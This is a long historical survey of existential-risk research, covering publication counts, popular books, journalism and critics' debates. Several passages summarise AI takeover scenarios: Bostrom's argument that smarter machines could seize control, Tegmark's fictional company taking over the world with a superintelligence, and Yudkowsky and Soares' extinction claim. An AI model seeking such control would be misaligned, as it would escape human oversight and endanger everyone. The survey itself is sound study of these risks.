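| Climate change | routes from warming to global catastrophe |
| Governance | international institutions, rules for geoengineering |
| Pandemics | COVID-19, diseases that spread from animals |
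| Transhumanism | whether biology could make people morally better |
| Global resilience and food security | feeding people after a volcanic or nuclear winter |
| Risk management and mitigation | linked crises, fragile supply chains |
| Reasoning and risk | biases in judgement, the influence of science fiction |
| Emerging biotechnologies, emerging futures | synthetic biology and its misuse |

A referee of the preprint, *The State of Global Catastrophic Risk Research* (2024), approved of the method but noted that it relied on the researchers' own judgements, so another team would be unlikely to get exactly the same clusters. Some of the sorting is odd; for example, Toby Ord's book *The Precipice*, a survey of all existential risks, is in the food cluster. Most papers in the pandemics cluster use "existential risk" only as a general description of danger, so the cluster's size overstates how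 much the field worked on pandemics.

Artificial intelligence was the largest subject, with about a quarter of the documents in a typical year, and climate change was a close second. Nuclear war did not form a cluster. Jehn and colleagues think this is because specialists on nuclear war had their own literature decades before anyone coined the two search terms, and had no need to cite the newer work. Jehn and colleagues also found little on asteroids or ecosystem collapse.

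The map therefore shows what people who use the field's vocabulary write about, which may differ considerably from what worries everybody else. Jehn and colleagues cite a study by Boyd and Wilson, who searched the United Nations digital library for mentions of existential hazards and found that 69% concerned nuclear war.

The preprint attributed AI's prominence to the field's origins. One referee objected that Bostrom's 2002 paper had only one paragraph on AI and the 2008 book *Global Catastrophic Risks* only one chapter, and that the emphasis came later. In the published version, Jehn and colleagues accept that the 2002 paper mentioned AI only in passing, but still say that much of the early work gave it major attention. Sandberg's account, in which researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute turned to AI around 2010, fits the referee's chronology better.

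### Growth and the dip in 2020

The number of documents per year rose from about 10 in 2010 to more than 150 in 2023. It grew by an average of about 23% a year, doubling roughly every three years and four months. The yearly counts still include false positives and papers that mention the terms only in passing. If OpenAlex has the full text of more of the recent papers than of the older ones, it will also find more passing mentions in recent years. These problems could inflate the growth rate, but they are unlikely to account for a fifteenfold increase.

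The subjects also changed. Work on foundations and governance made up a larger share of the literature before 2010 than after. Research on food after a catastrophe became a cluster only in 2015. That year, David Denkenberger and Joshua Pearce published a paper comparing the cost-effectiveness of foods that people could produce without normal harvests, and Seth Baum and others published one on ways to make the food supply more resilient. Most later papers in the cluster build on these two.

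In 2020 the total fell, although scientific output as a whole did not. Only the pandemics cluster grew that year. Jehn and colleagues suggest that researchers put their usual subjects aside to work on COVID-19, either through academic papers or through practical projects that produced no papers. Jan Kulveit's forecasting at the Future of Humanity Institute was one such practical project. Another study found the same pattern in the life sciences, where papers on COVID-19 rose rapidly in 2020 and those on all other topics declined.

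The explanation is plausible, but a single year is weak evidence for it. Journal articles often take many months to appear, so researchers must have written much of what came out in early 2020 before the pandemic. The field was also small enough for chance to affect the counts. One special issue, such as the 2018 issue of *Futures* with its fifteen papers, could noticeably raise a year's total.

### Sorting papers by hand and by machine

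An earlier project started from a much wider search and asked people to judge the results. *Accumulating evidence using crowdsourcing and machine learning* (Shackelford, Kemp and colleagues, 2019) described a "living bibliography" of existential risk that the researchers updated every month. They searched Scopus for some thirty phrases, including "doomsday", "end of the world" and "human survival". By the end of August 2018 the search had found 12,635 publications, most of them irrelevant.

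Anyone could visit the project's website, read a title and abstract, and mark the publication as relevant or irrelevant. Under the instructions, a publication was relevant if it was explicitly about the possibility, probability, impact or management of a global catastrophe, defined as one that kills at least about 10 million people. An estimate of the chance that an asteroid kills everyone would qualify, but geological evidence of a past impact would not. Fifty-one people assessed 10,001 publications between them, of which 2,313 were marked relevant by at least one person.

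The volunteers often disagreed about which publications were relevant. Two or more volunteers assessed 5,961 of the publications. At least one chose "relevant" for 1,722 of these, but a second did so for only 628. Volunteers agreed most about biotechnology, at 74% against an average of 56%, while their agreement about war, ecosystems or volcanoes did not differ significantly from the average. Shackelford and colleagues concluded that some subjects may define the field more clearly than others, and warned against marginalising the rest.

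The researchers used the volunteers' labels to train a neural network, a program that learns patterns from examples. The network took the first 200 words of each abstract, converted each word into a list of numbers representing its relationship to other words, and calculated the probability that the publication was relevant. The researchers trained it on 80% of the labelled publications that had abstracts and tested it on the other 20%.

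They then had to choose how high a probability should count as a "yes". A low threshold catches more of the relevant papers but also lets in more irrelevant ones. Recall is the share of relevant papers that the program finds, and precision is the share of its selections that really are relevant. The last two columns below apply three different thresholds to the 2,758 publications that nobody had read yet:

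| Setting | Recall | Precision | Papers selected | Estimated number relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High recall | 96% | 24% | 1,258 | 305 |
| Medium recall | 75% | 33% | 696 | 233 |
| Low recall | 50% | 50% | 243 | 122 |

On the high-recall setting, a person would still have to read 46% of the abstracts, and three out of four of those would be irrelevant. This is a useful saving, but the program could not replace human readers. The project used it to email suggestions to the volunteers, and added new papers only after somebody had checked them. The scores also measure agreement with labels that the human readers had trouble agreeing on.

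Shackelford and colleagues considered their bibliography a reply to the dung-beetle comparison because it showed a "voluminous" literature. But their definition covers any disaster that kills 10 million people, whereas Bostrom had counted papers on extinction, so both could be right.

The two projects also give very different totals. The trend line that Shackelford and colleagues fitted to the relevant publications passes through roughly 100 for 2010, ten times Jehn and colleagues' figure for that year. Shackelford and colleagues used broader search terms and counted a publication as relevant if it received a single vote, which probably explains most of the difference.

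The trends are harder to reconcile. Jehn and colleagues say that the older dataset shows the same overall growth as theirs, but Shackelford and colleagues, whose figures ended in 2017, reported a rapid rise after 2000 and a rapid fall after 2010. Volunteers kept adding to the bibliography after that paper appeared, so a later version may show a different trend. At least for the first half of the 2010s, the direction of the trend seems to depend on who counted the publications and how.

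### Who wrote the papers

Authors in the United States and Britain contributed around 60% of the publications in the later study. Authors in Germany, Australia and Canada also contributed a substantial number, and very few authors came from outside the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. The method probably exaggerates this concentration, because both search terms are English. The search would have missed a Russian paper on nuclear winter unless its title, abstract or text contained one of those terms.

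About 75% of the authors were men, as were all ten of the most prolific. Men made up about 85% of authors in the food cluster, and only pandemics and biotechnology came close to an even split. Jehn and colleagues obtained these figures using a program that infers gender from first names. It can misclassify individuals and does not account for anyone who is neither a man nor a woman. But for the true split to be even, at least a third of the authors classified as men would have to be women, which seems unlikely.

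The figure is less informative about the cause. Men outnumber women in science generally, and by a wide margin in philosophy and some of the technical subjects from which the field recruited, so the field may have inherited the imbalance. Critics have nevertheless made its narrow membership one of their main complaints.

A few people wrote a large part of the literature. Baum and Denkenberger published the most documents, and many of the other prolific authors also worked on food. Several of them belonged to four centres: ALLFED, the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, and the two institutes at Oxford and Cambridge. A small group produced most of the papers in the foundations cluster and especially the food cluster, whereas the work on climate change and pandemics came from many authors who may have written on catastrophic risk only once.

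One of the referees pointed out that publishing a lot is different from being influential, so the published version of the study also considers citations and OpenAlex's relevance score. By these measures the leading works are Bostrom's 2002 paper, the 2008 book and *The Precipice*, though Bostrom's *Superintelligence* has more citations than any of them. Three of these four works are books, and two of those were written for a wide readership, so counting every document equally misses much of how the ideas spread.

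Both counts come largely from insiders. Jehn works at ALLFED, as does one of his co-authors, and three others listed the Cambridge centre as an affiliation. Baum and Denkenberger commented on drafts, and Open Philanthropy paid for the research. Denkenberger and two of the Cambridge researchers, Luke Kemp and Lalitha Sundaram, had also worked on the earlier bibliography. People in the field are well placed to recognise relevant papers, but they also decided what counted as part of the field.

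### Work that the searches missed

Jehn was the lead author of a 2024 study of how seaweed could feed people after a nuclear war, but his own review left it out because it never uses either search term. The review left out recent models of the climate after a nuclear war, and of the harvest failures that would follow, for the same reason. Papers on technical details have little reason to mention existential risk, even when worry about it motivated the research.

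Bibliographic coupling often left books out of the main network, along with documents whose reference lists were missing or wrong in OpenAlex. Jehn and colleagues went through the excluded documents by hand and found several important ones, including a long report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith on whether AI systems that seek power are an existential risk. They discuss these documents in the review but did not add them to the clusters. Scopus covers mainly journal articles, so the living bibliography lacked popular books such as Martin Rees's *Our Final Century*.

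The largest gap in these counts is probably in research on AI. Much of the technical work appears on websites such as the AI Alignment Forum, and general discussion of catastrophic risk often takes place on the Effective Altruism Forum. Scholarly catalogues include neither. A 2022 study that collected AI research from many kinds of sources found that only a small fraction had gone through normal academic channels. AI was already the largest subject in the published literature, and counting the forums would probably make its lead much bigger.

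## Books and journalism: how writers presented the subject

People outside universities were much more likely to come across existential risk in a book, a magazine or a podcast than in a journal. Six books published between 2014 and 2020 show how writers explained it to the public. Five of the writers had founded or worked at one of the field's research centres, and the sixth, Bryan Walsh, was a journalist.

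Beard and Torres mention earlier works such as Winston Churchill's 1920s magazine essay "Shall We All Commit Suicide?" and Jonathan Schell's "The Fate of the Earth", which appeared in *The New Yorker*. Churchill had just lived through a world war, and Schell could describe what happened at Hiroshima. Writers in the late 2010s also had to explain dangers that had never killed anyone.

### Six books compared

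Three of the books are about artificial intelligence alone. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom argued that a machine much more intelligent than people might take control of the future, and that nobody yet knew how to make it safe. The physicist Max Tegmark wrote about the same prospect in *Life 3.0* (2017), whose title refers to life that can redesign its body as well as its mind. In *Human Compatible* (2019), Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard university textbook on AI, proposed a different way to design the machines.

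The other three books cover many dangers. Martin Rees published *On the Future* in 2018, and Walsh, a former *Time* reporter and editor, published *End Times* in 2019. Ord (2020) argued in *The Precipice* that protecting humanity's future is the defining challenge of our time.

| Book | Where it starts | Main reason to care | Tone | Treatment of uncertainty | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
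| *Superintelligence* | AI only | people could lose control of their future | dense, dry | constant hedging, surveys of experts | research on control and strategy |
| *Life 3.0* | AI only | the chance to choose a good future | enthusiastic | many scenarios, no single forecast | public debate about which future people want |
| *On the Future* | climate and energy | duty to later generations | calm | trends separated from guesses | long-term planning |
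| *End Times* | asteroids and volcanoes | survival | brisk reportage | experts who disagree | prevention and preparation |
| *Human Compatible* | AI only | machines may pursue the wrong goals | lucid, combative | breakthroughs that nobody foresaw | a change in how researchers build AI |
| *The Precipice* | a nuclear near miss | humanity's long-term potential | solemn, hopeful | explicit odds, details in the notes | careers, donations and public discussion |

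The three broader books start with something familiar. According to Publishers Weekly's review, Rees's *On the Future* covers clean energy and climate change, then genetics, before turning to automation and AI. Walsh starts with asteroids, a familiar danger because of the dinosaurs' extinction.

Ord opens with the Soviet submarine B-59 during the Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962. American warships were dropping depth charges as warning shots, the submarine had lost radio contact, and crew members were fainting in the heat. The captain ordered his men to prepare a nuclear torpedo. He needed the political officer's consent and got it. On any of the other three submarines in the group, that would have been enough to fire. But B-59 also happened to carry the flotilla's commander, Vasili Arkhipov, who refused to consent.

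Ord concedes that nobody knows exactly what would have followed if Arkhipov had agreed. Even so, the story gives readers a person to identify with and a clear sense that events could have gone differently, which a probability cannot. It also puts nuclear war before AI, although Ord estimates that AI is a hundred times more likely to cause an existential catastrophe in the coming century. By the time he reaches AI, he has already convinced the reader that clever people can bring the world close to ruin by accident. That makes his claim about AI easier to accept, although no comparable record supports it.

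Writers who began with AI had no real near miss to describe, so they used invented stories. Bostrom told a fable about sparrows who decide to raise an owl as a servant before they have worked out how to tame one. Tegmark began with a long story about a company that secretly builds a superintelligent program and uses it to take over the world. Russell imagined that an alien civilisation emails humanity to say it will arrive in a few decades, and humanity sends back an out-of-office reply.

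Bostrom had himself warned of "good-story bias", which Beard and Torres explain as the tendency to favour scenarios that make an exciting plot and to dismiss dull ones that may be more likely. His fable of the sparrows is clearly not a forecast, but readers could mistake Tegmark's story for one because its details are realistic. Each added detail makes a story more convincing while making that exact sequence of events less probable.

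Readers could follow Bostrom's main argument without a story or any knowledge of computers. As the Future of Humanity Institute summarized it, other animals have stronger muscles or sharper claws, but humans dominate the planet because they have cleverer brains. If machines became cleverer than humans, they might take over that position. The argument leaves open whether machines will become that clever and whether their goals would conflict with human interests. Most of *Superintelligence* is about those questions.

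### Humanity at sixteen

The argument from expected value is hard to present to general readers because it multiplies tiny probabilities by trillions of people who don't exist. Ord mostly avoids putting it that way. In a short passage in his first chapter, he notes that the fossil record suggests a typical mammal species survives for about a million years, then asks the reader to think of that span as an eighty-year human life.

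Each year of the imagined life stands for 12,500 years, and *Homo sapiens* is about 200,000 years old, so humanity is 16 years old on this scale. Ord describes this as "just old enough to get ourselves in serious trouble". People invented writing about five months ago and the atomic bomb two days ago.

Ord's comparison of humanity to a sixteen-year-old makes large numbers manageable, and it also lets readers feel extinction as a life cut short before they have taken a position on the moral status of future people. Philosophers such as Jan Narveson object to counting people who may never exist, but almost everyone thinks it is terrible when a sixteen-year-old dies. Because teenagers usually grow up, the comparison also suggests that the danger is a phase and that humanity will become wise if it can get through it.

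Those suggestions come from the metaphor, and the fossil record does not support them. Ord's own figures would allow other ages. *Homo erectus* lasted almost two million years, and by that standard humanity would be about eight years old. The Earth should stay habitable for roughly a billion years, and on that scale humanity is not quite six days old. Species also do not age as people do. If species typically last a million years because accidents eventually wipe them out, one that has survived for 200,000 years may still have an expected million years left. Ord immediately points out that humanity is not a typical species, since it can both destroy itself and protect itself. He uses the comparison to introduce the idea and then moves on to the longer timescales.

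Rees used a different device for a similar purpose. *On the Future* opens with aliens who have watched the Earth for its entire 45 million centuries, according to New York Journal of Books' review. For most of that time they would have seen continents drift and species come and go. Farming and cities would have spread only in the last hundred centuries. The reader concludes that the present is unusual without accepting any claim about future people. But rapid change isn't necessarily dangerous, so Rees still has to argue for each risk separately.

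Ord also spends much of his first chapter on how human life has improved. Before the Industrial Revolution, he writes, 19 out of 20 people lived on less than the equivalent of two dollars a day, compared with one in ten now. Only a tenth of the world's people could read and write, whereas more than eight in ten can today. The book's argument depends on this optimism, because extinction destroys more of value if the future would have been good, and a reader who thinks that human life is mostly misery has less reason to want it to continue for a million years. Ord recognises that a writer could choose facts to produce a simple story of improvement, but he believes that the overall trend is clear.

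Ord also gives a personal reason. His earlier work was on global poverty, and he pledged to donate at least a tenth of his income for life. He says he turned to the long-term future reluctantly because it seemed so abstract, so sceptical readers learn that he once shared their doubt. He now thinks future people may be even less able to protect themselves than today's poor.

### Hope, hedging and praise

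The authors tried hard not to sound alarmist or pessimistic. Ord writes in his introduction that *The Precipice* is "not a pessimistic book". CSER, introducing *On the Future*, listed "alarmist rhetoric, and pessimism" among the habits that Rees wanted to correct. Reviewers generally agreed with this description of Rees's tone. Kirkus Reviews called the book "cautiously optimistic", and Inside Higher Ed's reviewer found it encouraging but "by no means merely a happiness pill".

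Rees had sounded gloomier fifteen years earlier. His previous book on the subject was called *Our Final Century* in Britain and *Our Final Hour* in the United States, according to Princeton University Press. *On the Future* has a much milder title, though it covers many of the same dangers. In *The perils of not thinking ahead*, the historian of science Stanley (2019) read it as a plea to pay attention to the future, not really as an attempt to predict it.

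A hopeful tone suits writers who want readers to act, since people who think disaster is inevitable have no reason to help. It also fits the beliefs of most of these writers, who thought technology could make the future far better than the present and wanted to avoid catastrophe so that people could enjoy that future. Readers who expect little from technology may find the hope less persuasive than the warnings.

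Uncertainty was harder to handle. Ord says that in writing *The Precipice* he was "ruthless" in moving jargon and the defensive qualifications typical of academic writing into notes and appendices. A reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews reassured readers that only about 250 of the book's 480 pages are main text. Ord also says he included important points that go against his case. Even so, someone who reads only the main text gets the numbers and the story without many of the qualifications. Bostrom kept his doubts in the main text of *Superintelligence*, which made the book more careful but much slower to read.

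*Superintelligence* sold well. In his later book *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom recalled it as a surprise *New York Times* bestseller. In 2016 Oxford University Press issued a paperback with a new afterword and advertised it as suitable for the general reader. Bill Gates recommended the book, and Elon Musk called it worth reading. A place on a bestseller list shows that a book sold quickly for a time, but not how many copies it sold in total or how many buyers finished it.

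The promotional endorsements are better evidence of ties among the experts than of public opinion. The Norwegian bookseller Akademika reproduces Russell's and Rees's endorsements of *Superintelligence*, and 80,000 Hours' page for *The Precipice* carries Tegmark's and Russell's endorsements of Ord. The same few experts were writing the books and recommending one another's. This is normal in publishing, but a reader might mistake it for independent agreement.

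People outside the circle also praised *The Precipice*. Its website quotes the *Spectator*, which called the book "splendid", and the *Evening Standard*, which compared it with Yuval Noah Harari's bestseller *Sapiens*. Publishers leave out bad reviews, so these quotations show only that some critics liked the book. One reader who was not an effective altruist reviewed it on the movement's forum and found it "full of bittersweet optimism".

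Several authors could already speak to government officials directly. Rees sat in the House of Lords and had been president of the Royal Society, and Ord had advised the World Health Organization and the UK Prime Minister's Office. Book sales alone are therefore a poor measure of any influence their ideas had.

Less famous books made the case in other ways. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström argued in *Here Be Dragons* (2016) that governments and scientists should stop assuming that all scientific progress is good. Émile Torres, who later became one of the field's harshest critics, wrote *The End* (2016) on religious and secular ideas of apocalypse. Torres also wrote *Morality, Foresight, and Human Flourishing* (2017), an introduction to existential risks with a foreword by Rees. Thomas Moynihan told Hear This Idea that he wrote *X-Risk* because he could find hundreds of books on the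 history of the apocalypse but none on the history of the idea of extinction.

### Future Perfect

The American news site Vox launched a section called Future Perfect on 15 October 2018 to cover the world from the perspective of effective altruism. Nieman Lab's *Will Vox’s new section on effective altruism…well, do any good?* (2018) reported that the Rockefeller Foundation had given $380,000 over 14 months to start it. Dylan Matthews, who had written about donating a kidney to a stranger, led the section with the editor Elbert Ventura. The section also had a twice-weekly newsletter and a weekly podcast.

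Existential risk was only one of the subjects Vox's Future Perfect covered. The Rockefeller Foundation's spokesman talked mainly about lifting people out of poverty, and the first day's articles included an interview with Bill Gates and a piece on epidemics by the official who had coordinated President Obama's response to Ebola. Kelsey Piper, one of the first staff writers, wrote long articles explaining why someone might worry about AI or biological weapons, and shorter news stories about advances in AI. Vox expected every article to make sense to an intelligent reader with no background in the subject.

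In *Future Perfect*, a talk to effective altruists about the section's first year, Piper said that about 10,000 people read nearly everything it published. One article on the backlash against plant-based meat reached 2.5 million viewers in a few days. Articles on AI did "pretty well", while those on global health and development rarely reached anyone beyond the regular readers. This is one insider's account, with round numbers, but it suggests that AI interested people outside the movement.

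Page views show little about what readers believed afterwards. Piper's firmest evidence of an effect was that donors to charities recommended by GiveWell, which looks for the most cost-effective ones, had credited Vox with about $250,000 of gifts in 2018. She thought the true sum was probably larger because many donors never say what prompted them. But Future Perfect existed for less than three months of that year. The gifts also went to charities for the poor, so they are no evidence that anyone changed their mind about extinction.

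The grant freed the writers from the page-view targets that other parts of Vox had to meet. Piper said that without such money the section would probably have published more about AI and plant-based meat, because those articles attracted readers. Commercial pressure would therefore have increased coverage of existential risk from AI more than coverage of supervolcanoes or food after a nuclear war, unless those topics proved equally popular.

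Piper, Matthews and Vox's co-founder Ezra Klein all considered themselves effective altruists, which raised a question about their independence. Piper said that Vox would probably refuse money directly from Open Philanthropy, and that she would report on GiveWell if it turned out to be "fraudulently buying yachts". Her later work is evidence of her independence. In 2022 she published messages in which Sam Bankman-Fried, a major donor to effective altruism, discussed the collapse of his cryptocurrency exchange. In 2024 she revealed that OpenAI had made departing employees sign agreements not to criticise it.

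The Rockefeller Foundation did not renew its grant. The EA Forum's *Future Perfect* entry lists James McClave, Animal Charity Evaluators and the BEMC Foundation as the main donors from 2020 to 2023. LittleSis, a volunteer-run database, also lists Bankman-Fried's family foundation as a donor to Vox, but gives no amount or purpose. By August 2022 the section had nine staff, including Walsh, who wrote *End Times*.

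Piper also worried that publicity could do harm. An article about biological weapons might draw attention to a powerful way of hurting people, while one about AI might teach readers the wrong lesson. The easier story to tell about AI is that careless companies will do something stupid unless governments regulate them. She thought people might need to understand that any developer, including a careful one or a government, could run into technical problems that nobody knows how to solve. If the public believed only the easier story, it might support rules that exhausted its patience without addressing those problems.

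### BBC Future and the podcasts

In 2019 Richard Fisher, the editor of BBC Future, a features section of the BBC's website, commissioned a series called Deep Civilisation. Its aim, as quoted by the Long Now Foundation, was to "stand back from the daily news cycle". Fisher's opening essay began with his young daughter, who could live to see the year 2100. As Ord had with the sixteen-year-old, he wrote about one person readers could imagine instead of a vast number of future people.

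Sandberg, who wrote the last essay, listed fourteen essays in the series. Five came from researchers at three of the field's centres, in Oxford, Cambridge and the United States. Luke Kemp of the Cambridge centre, CSER, asked whether modern civilisation was heading for collapse, and the centre summarised his answer as "worryingly, the signs are worsening". Others wrote about religion, art and how to build something that lasts 10,000 years, so catastrophe was a smaller part of the series than its most alarming headlines suggest. Because the researchers wrote their own essays, their knowledge reached readers with little distortion, but nobody questioned them as a reporter might have.

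Fisher later described a response he often met and called "resigned nihilism", in which people say the long view is all very well, but we'll all be gone. Anyone who talks about the distant future then seems either too optimistic or indifferent to present suffering.

Podcasts covered the subject at greater length. Josh Clark, co-host of the popular show *Stuff You Should Know*, presented *The End of the World*, a ten-episode series that began in November 2018. Radio Ink announced that philosophers, economists, astrobiologists and transhumanists would take part. Quill Podcasting's *The End Of The World with Josh Clark* (2019) praised his low-key manner and reported a listener rating of 4.9. People who enjoy a podcast are the most likely to finish and rate it, so the score doesn't measure how many people listened or what they learned.

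Clark said in Brooklyn Paper's *Doomsday talk*, an interview before a live version of the show, that he wanted to "raise the alarm without being alarmist". He then compared AI research to "releasing loaded guns out into the wild" and said that without a way to make machines friendly "we are toast". He hoped his audience would feel inspired to do something, but didn't suggest what in the interview. Most of the popular writers had the same problem, because a listener who isn't a scientist, an official or a wealthy donor has few obvious options.

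80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice to people who want to do good, published long podcast interviews with researchers, which often ended with jobs that listeners might apply for. In the notes for *Kelsey Piper on whether journalists have room to write about important things*, the hosts wrote that such subjects got so little space elsewhere because competition pushes news sites towards political stories that take a few hours to produce and attract clicks. The interviews suited people who were already willing to consider a new career, a much narrower audience than Clark's.

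### The books of 2024 and 2025

Some later books on the subject were more hopeful or more alarmed. Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* (2024) asks what people would do with their lives if AI went right. Bostrom had hedged almost everything in *Superintelligence*, but Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that superhuman AI built with anything like current methods would almost certainly kill everyone. They call for an international agreement to stop its development, which gives ordinary readers something definite to demand from politicians. Their credibility also depends on a claim much stronger than Ord's odds.

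Kemp (2025), in *Goliath's Curse*, disagrees with the older books' account of history. He uses "Goliath" for a society in which some people dominate others to control energy and labour, and he thinks the word describes ancient Rome better than "civilisation" does. He argues that historians have lamented the fall of such societies because rulers and their scribes left most of the evidence. For example, the Egyptian governor Ankhtifi had his tomb inscribed with the claim that starving people were eating their children, but archaeologists have found little sign of mass death in that period, and the graves of ordinary people became richer.

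Kemp had been developing this argument since he wrote an essay for the magazine *Aeon*. CSER excerpted it in *Civilisational collapse has a bright past* (2019), which also starts with Ankhtifi. By the time of NDIAS's *EHUM Talk* (2023), a lecture at the University of Notre Dame, he was arguing that past collapses had usually been good for most people but future ones would not be. His book gives several reasons for the difference, including the world's roughly 10,000 nuclear warheads and its dependence on wheat, rice and maize for about two-thirds of its food energy.

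Kemp's most provocative modern example is Somalia, whose government collapsed in 1991. A decade later, maternal deaths had fallen by 30% and infant mortality by 24%, and Somalis had made more progress on most measures than people in neighbouring countries. Kemp admits that schooling and literacy got worse. But comparing life under the dictatorship with life ten years later leaves out the people who died in the collapse, including more than 200,000, by most estimates, in the famine of the early 1990s.

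Ord and Kemp give the reader different reasons to worry. Ord sees farming and the first states mainly as steps in a long growth of cooperation, and leaves "new dark ages" out of his book unless they are permanent. Kemp makes those dark ages his subject and sees the first states largely as systems of violence. He also criticises studies of global risk for working through "a checklist of different threats" and looking for a technical solution to each. He points out that the nuclear powers cut their stockpiles by about 80% after the diplomacy of the 1980s, but new arms races over algorithms and drones still followed.

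## Insiders' histories and critics' accounts

Since about 2018, researchers inside the field had been making versions of the complaint about checklists of threats that Kemp made in 2025. The history by Beard and Torres leads up to this complaint. They divide existential risk research into three "waves", a term they use for sets of ideas and working habits rather than generations or rival camps. Many people moved between the waves without feeling that they had changed their minds, and none has ended.

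### Three waves

Beard and Torres distinguish the waves by how researchers defined existential risk, what values motivated them, how they classified risks and which methods they used:

| | Transhumanist wave (from 2002) | Effective-altruist wave (after 2009) | Systemic wave (from about 2014) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition | permanent loss of humanity's potential, especially to reach "technological maturity" | loss of a large fraction of expected value | looser, often just extinction, collapse or global catastrophe |
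| Values | transhumanism and total utilitarianism | longtermism, usually with utilitarian leanings | several ethical views, more concern for people alive now |
| Classification | by outcome or by cause | by where extra effort would do most good | by weak points in the systems that people depend on |
| Methods | tracing causes, reasoning from our own place in history | expected value, subjective probabilities, expert surveys | ideas from disaster studies, earth science and public policy |

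Total utilitarians add up the well-being of everyone who will ever live, so they consider a larger happy population better than a smaller one. Technological maturity is Bostrom's term for the highest feasible level of economic productivity and control over nature.

One of the stranger methods of the transhumanist wave was the doomsday argument, which John Leslie defended at length in his 1996 book. It treats you as a random sample from all the humans who will ever live. Suppose that 100 billion people have been born so far. A random human has a one in two chance of being among them if the final total is 200 billion, but only a one in a thousand chance if it is 100 trillion. Being born this early is therefore 500 times as likely under the smaller total, so anyone who had thought the two totals equally likely should now expect humanity to end much sooner.

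According to Beard and Torres, people in the field widely accepted such arguments, while outsiders were generally sceptical. A sceptic can reject the starting assumption because nobody drew us at random from a group that includes people who don't exist yet.

The effective-altruist wave changed what counted as a disaster. If posthumans colonised the universe and reached technological maturity, Bostrom's definition would seem to class this as a success even if their civilisation contained far more suffering than happiness. Some effective altruists called such an outcome an "s-risk", a risk of suffering on an astronomical scale, and argued that it deserved much more attention, though they remained a minority. The movement's way of comparing causes also helps to explain why so many of its members worked on AI. Few other people were working on it, and members believed that additional researchers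 could make progress, even if they did not necessarily think AI was the most likely catastrophe.

In 2014, in an early example of the systemic wave, Seth Baum and the earth-system modeller Itsuki Handoh asked how much environmental change humanity could absorb before crossing a threshold and suffering irreversible harm. Later researchers proposed ranking risks by how many people and generations they would affect, how soon they would arrive and whether civilisation could avoid facing them. By these standards, climate change ranks above self-replicating nanobots, which may never exist.

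### Historians who take a side

Beard and Torres say that they belong to the systemic wave, and this affects how they tell the story. They end their accounts of the two earlier waves with the limitations of each, but end their account of the systemic wave with two lessons for the rest of the field. They admit that the newer researchers define their terms less precisely and that Baum and Handoh's framework has had little use, but they don't ask whether the systemic approach might have a serious flaw.

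Torres also appears in the history as the first scholar to propose the term "agential risk", meaning the danger from people or machines that would destroy the world, deliberately or by accident, if they had the means. Earlier, in *A New Typology of Risks* (Torres, 2015), Torres had tried to replace Bostrom and Ćirković's classification of catastrophes. A historian who took part in the events knows things an outsider would miss, but may overestimate the importance of their own or a friend's work.

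The division into waves fits ideas better than people. One of the main papers of the systemic wave has six authors, including Martin Rees, who had been warning about technological disasters since 2003, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had helped run Bostrom's institute. The publication counts give the history some independent support, because papers on definitions and future generations made up a larger share of the literature before 2010 than after.

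Two other critics, Cremer and Kemp, doubted that the systemic wave had become a real alternative to the older approach. In *Democratising Risk* (2021), they wrote that there still appeared to be "no coherent alternative". They noted that Bostrom's papers of 2002 and 2013 had 1,046 citations between them, whereas a leading systemic paper from 2018 had 24. But the older papers had been available for much longer. Per year since publication, they averaged about 39 citations each and the newer one about 8, a gap of roughly fivefold rather than fortyfold. Beard and Torres also thought that effective altruists with longtermist views might still be a large majority of the field's scholars. The systemic wave was therefore probably a minority position around 2020, even though their history ends with it.

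### "Sexy" and "unsexy" risks

Karin Kuhlemann, a lawyer and philosopher, gave the disagreement its most memorable vocabulary. In a talk at the 2018 Cambridge conference, *Sexy vs Unsexy catastrophic risks*, she argued that some dangers attract money and attention for reasons that have little to do with how serious they are. She developed the idea in a paper, *Complexity, creeping normalcy and conceit* (Kuhlemann, 2019), using three criteria:

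| | "Sexy" risks | "Unsexy" risks |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | neat: it is clear which disciplines should study them | messy: they cut across disciplines and government departments |
| Onset | sudden, from a few hours to a few years | gradual, so people get used to the damage |
| Cause | technology, which flatters human ingenuity | ordinary behaviour, such as having children and earning a living |

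Kuhlemann's "unsexy" risks include soil erosion, overfishing, shortages of fresh water, mass unemployment and, above all, overpopulation. Most of them would probably cause great harm without killing everyone. To a longtermist, that makes them less important than a small chance of extinction. She replied that extinction is bad mainly because of what it would do to living people. If so, a disaster that kills half of humanity is much closer in importance to one that kills everybody than longtermists hold, and researchers have less reason to treat extinction as a separate class.

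A risk can meet some of the three criteria without meeting them all. An asteroid impact is neat and sudden, but human technology doesn't cause it. Climate change is slow and messy, yet it had nearly as many publications as AI. Kuhlemann's labels therefore describe why some risks are hard to study better than they describe which ones researchers neglect.

Kuhlemann's choice of overpopulation as the most neglected risk is also open to dispute. She campaigned on population, and in HuffPost's *We Can't Tackle Overpopulation When The Time Comes* she compared human population growth to that of a mammal without predators. An interviewee in Farsight, a magazine about the future, called a focus on population alone a massive oversimplification. African land that could grow food may instead grow cut flowers for export, and the size of the local population does not explain that choice.

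### Boring apocalypses

Liu, Lauta and Maas (2018), three scholars of law and disasters in Copenhagen, made a related argument in *Governing Boring Apocalypses* without singling out population. They objected that researchers usually looked for a single event that could destroy humanity directly. They borrowed three terms from disaster studies: a hazard does the damage, a vulnerability is a weakness in society that makes people more likely to succumb to the hazard, and exposure is the number, scope and nature of the points where the two meet. A modest hazard could then be fatal to a society that was already fragile.

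Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh mention research on mass extinctions which suggests that communities of species had already lost resilience before an asteroid strike or massive eruptions wiped them out.

The six-author paper, which Shahar Avin led at Cambridge, also appeared in 2018. It sorted catastrophes by which critical system fails, how the damage spreads around the world and why people fail to prevent or limit it. The critical systems span seven levels, from basic physical conditions such as temperature, through cells and bodies, up to ecosystems and social systems such as food and health care. Damage can spread, for example, through the air, through trade networks or through things that copy themselves, such as viruses. Failures to prevent or limit it may involve biased individuals, a lack of trust, slow institutions or countries that don't coordinate.

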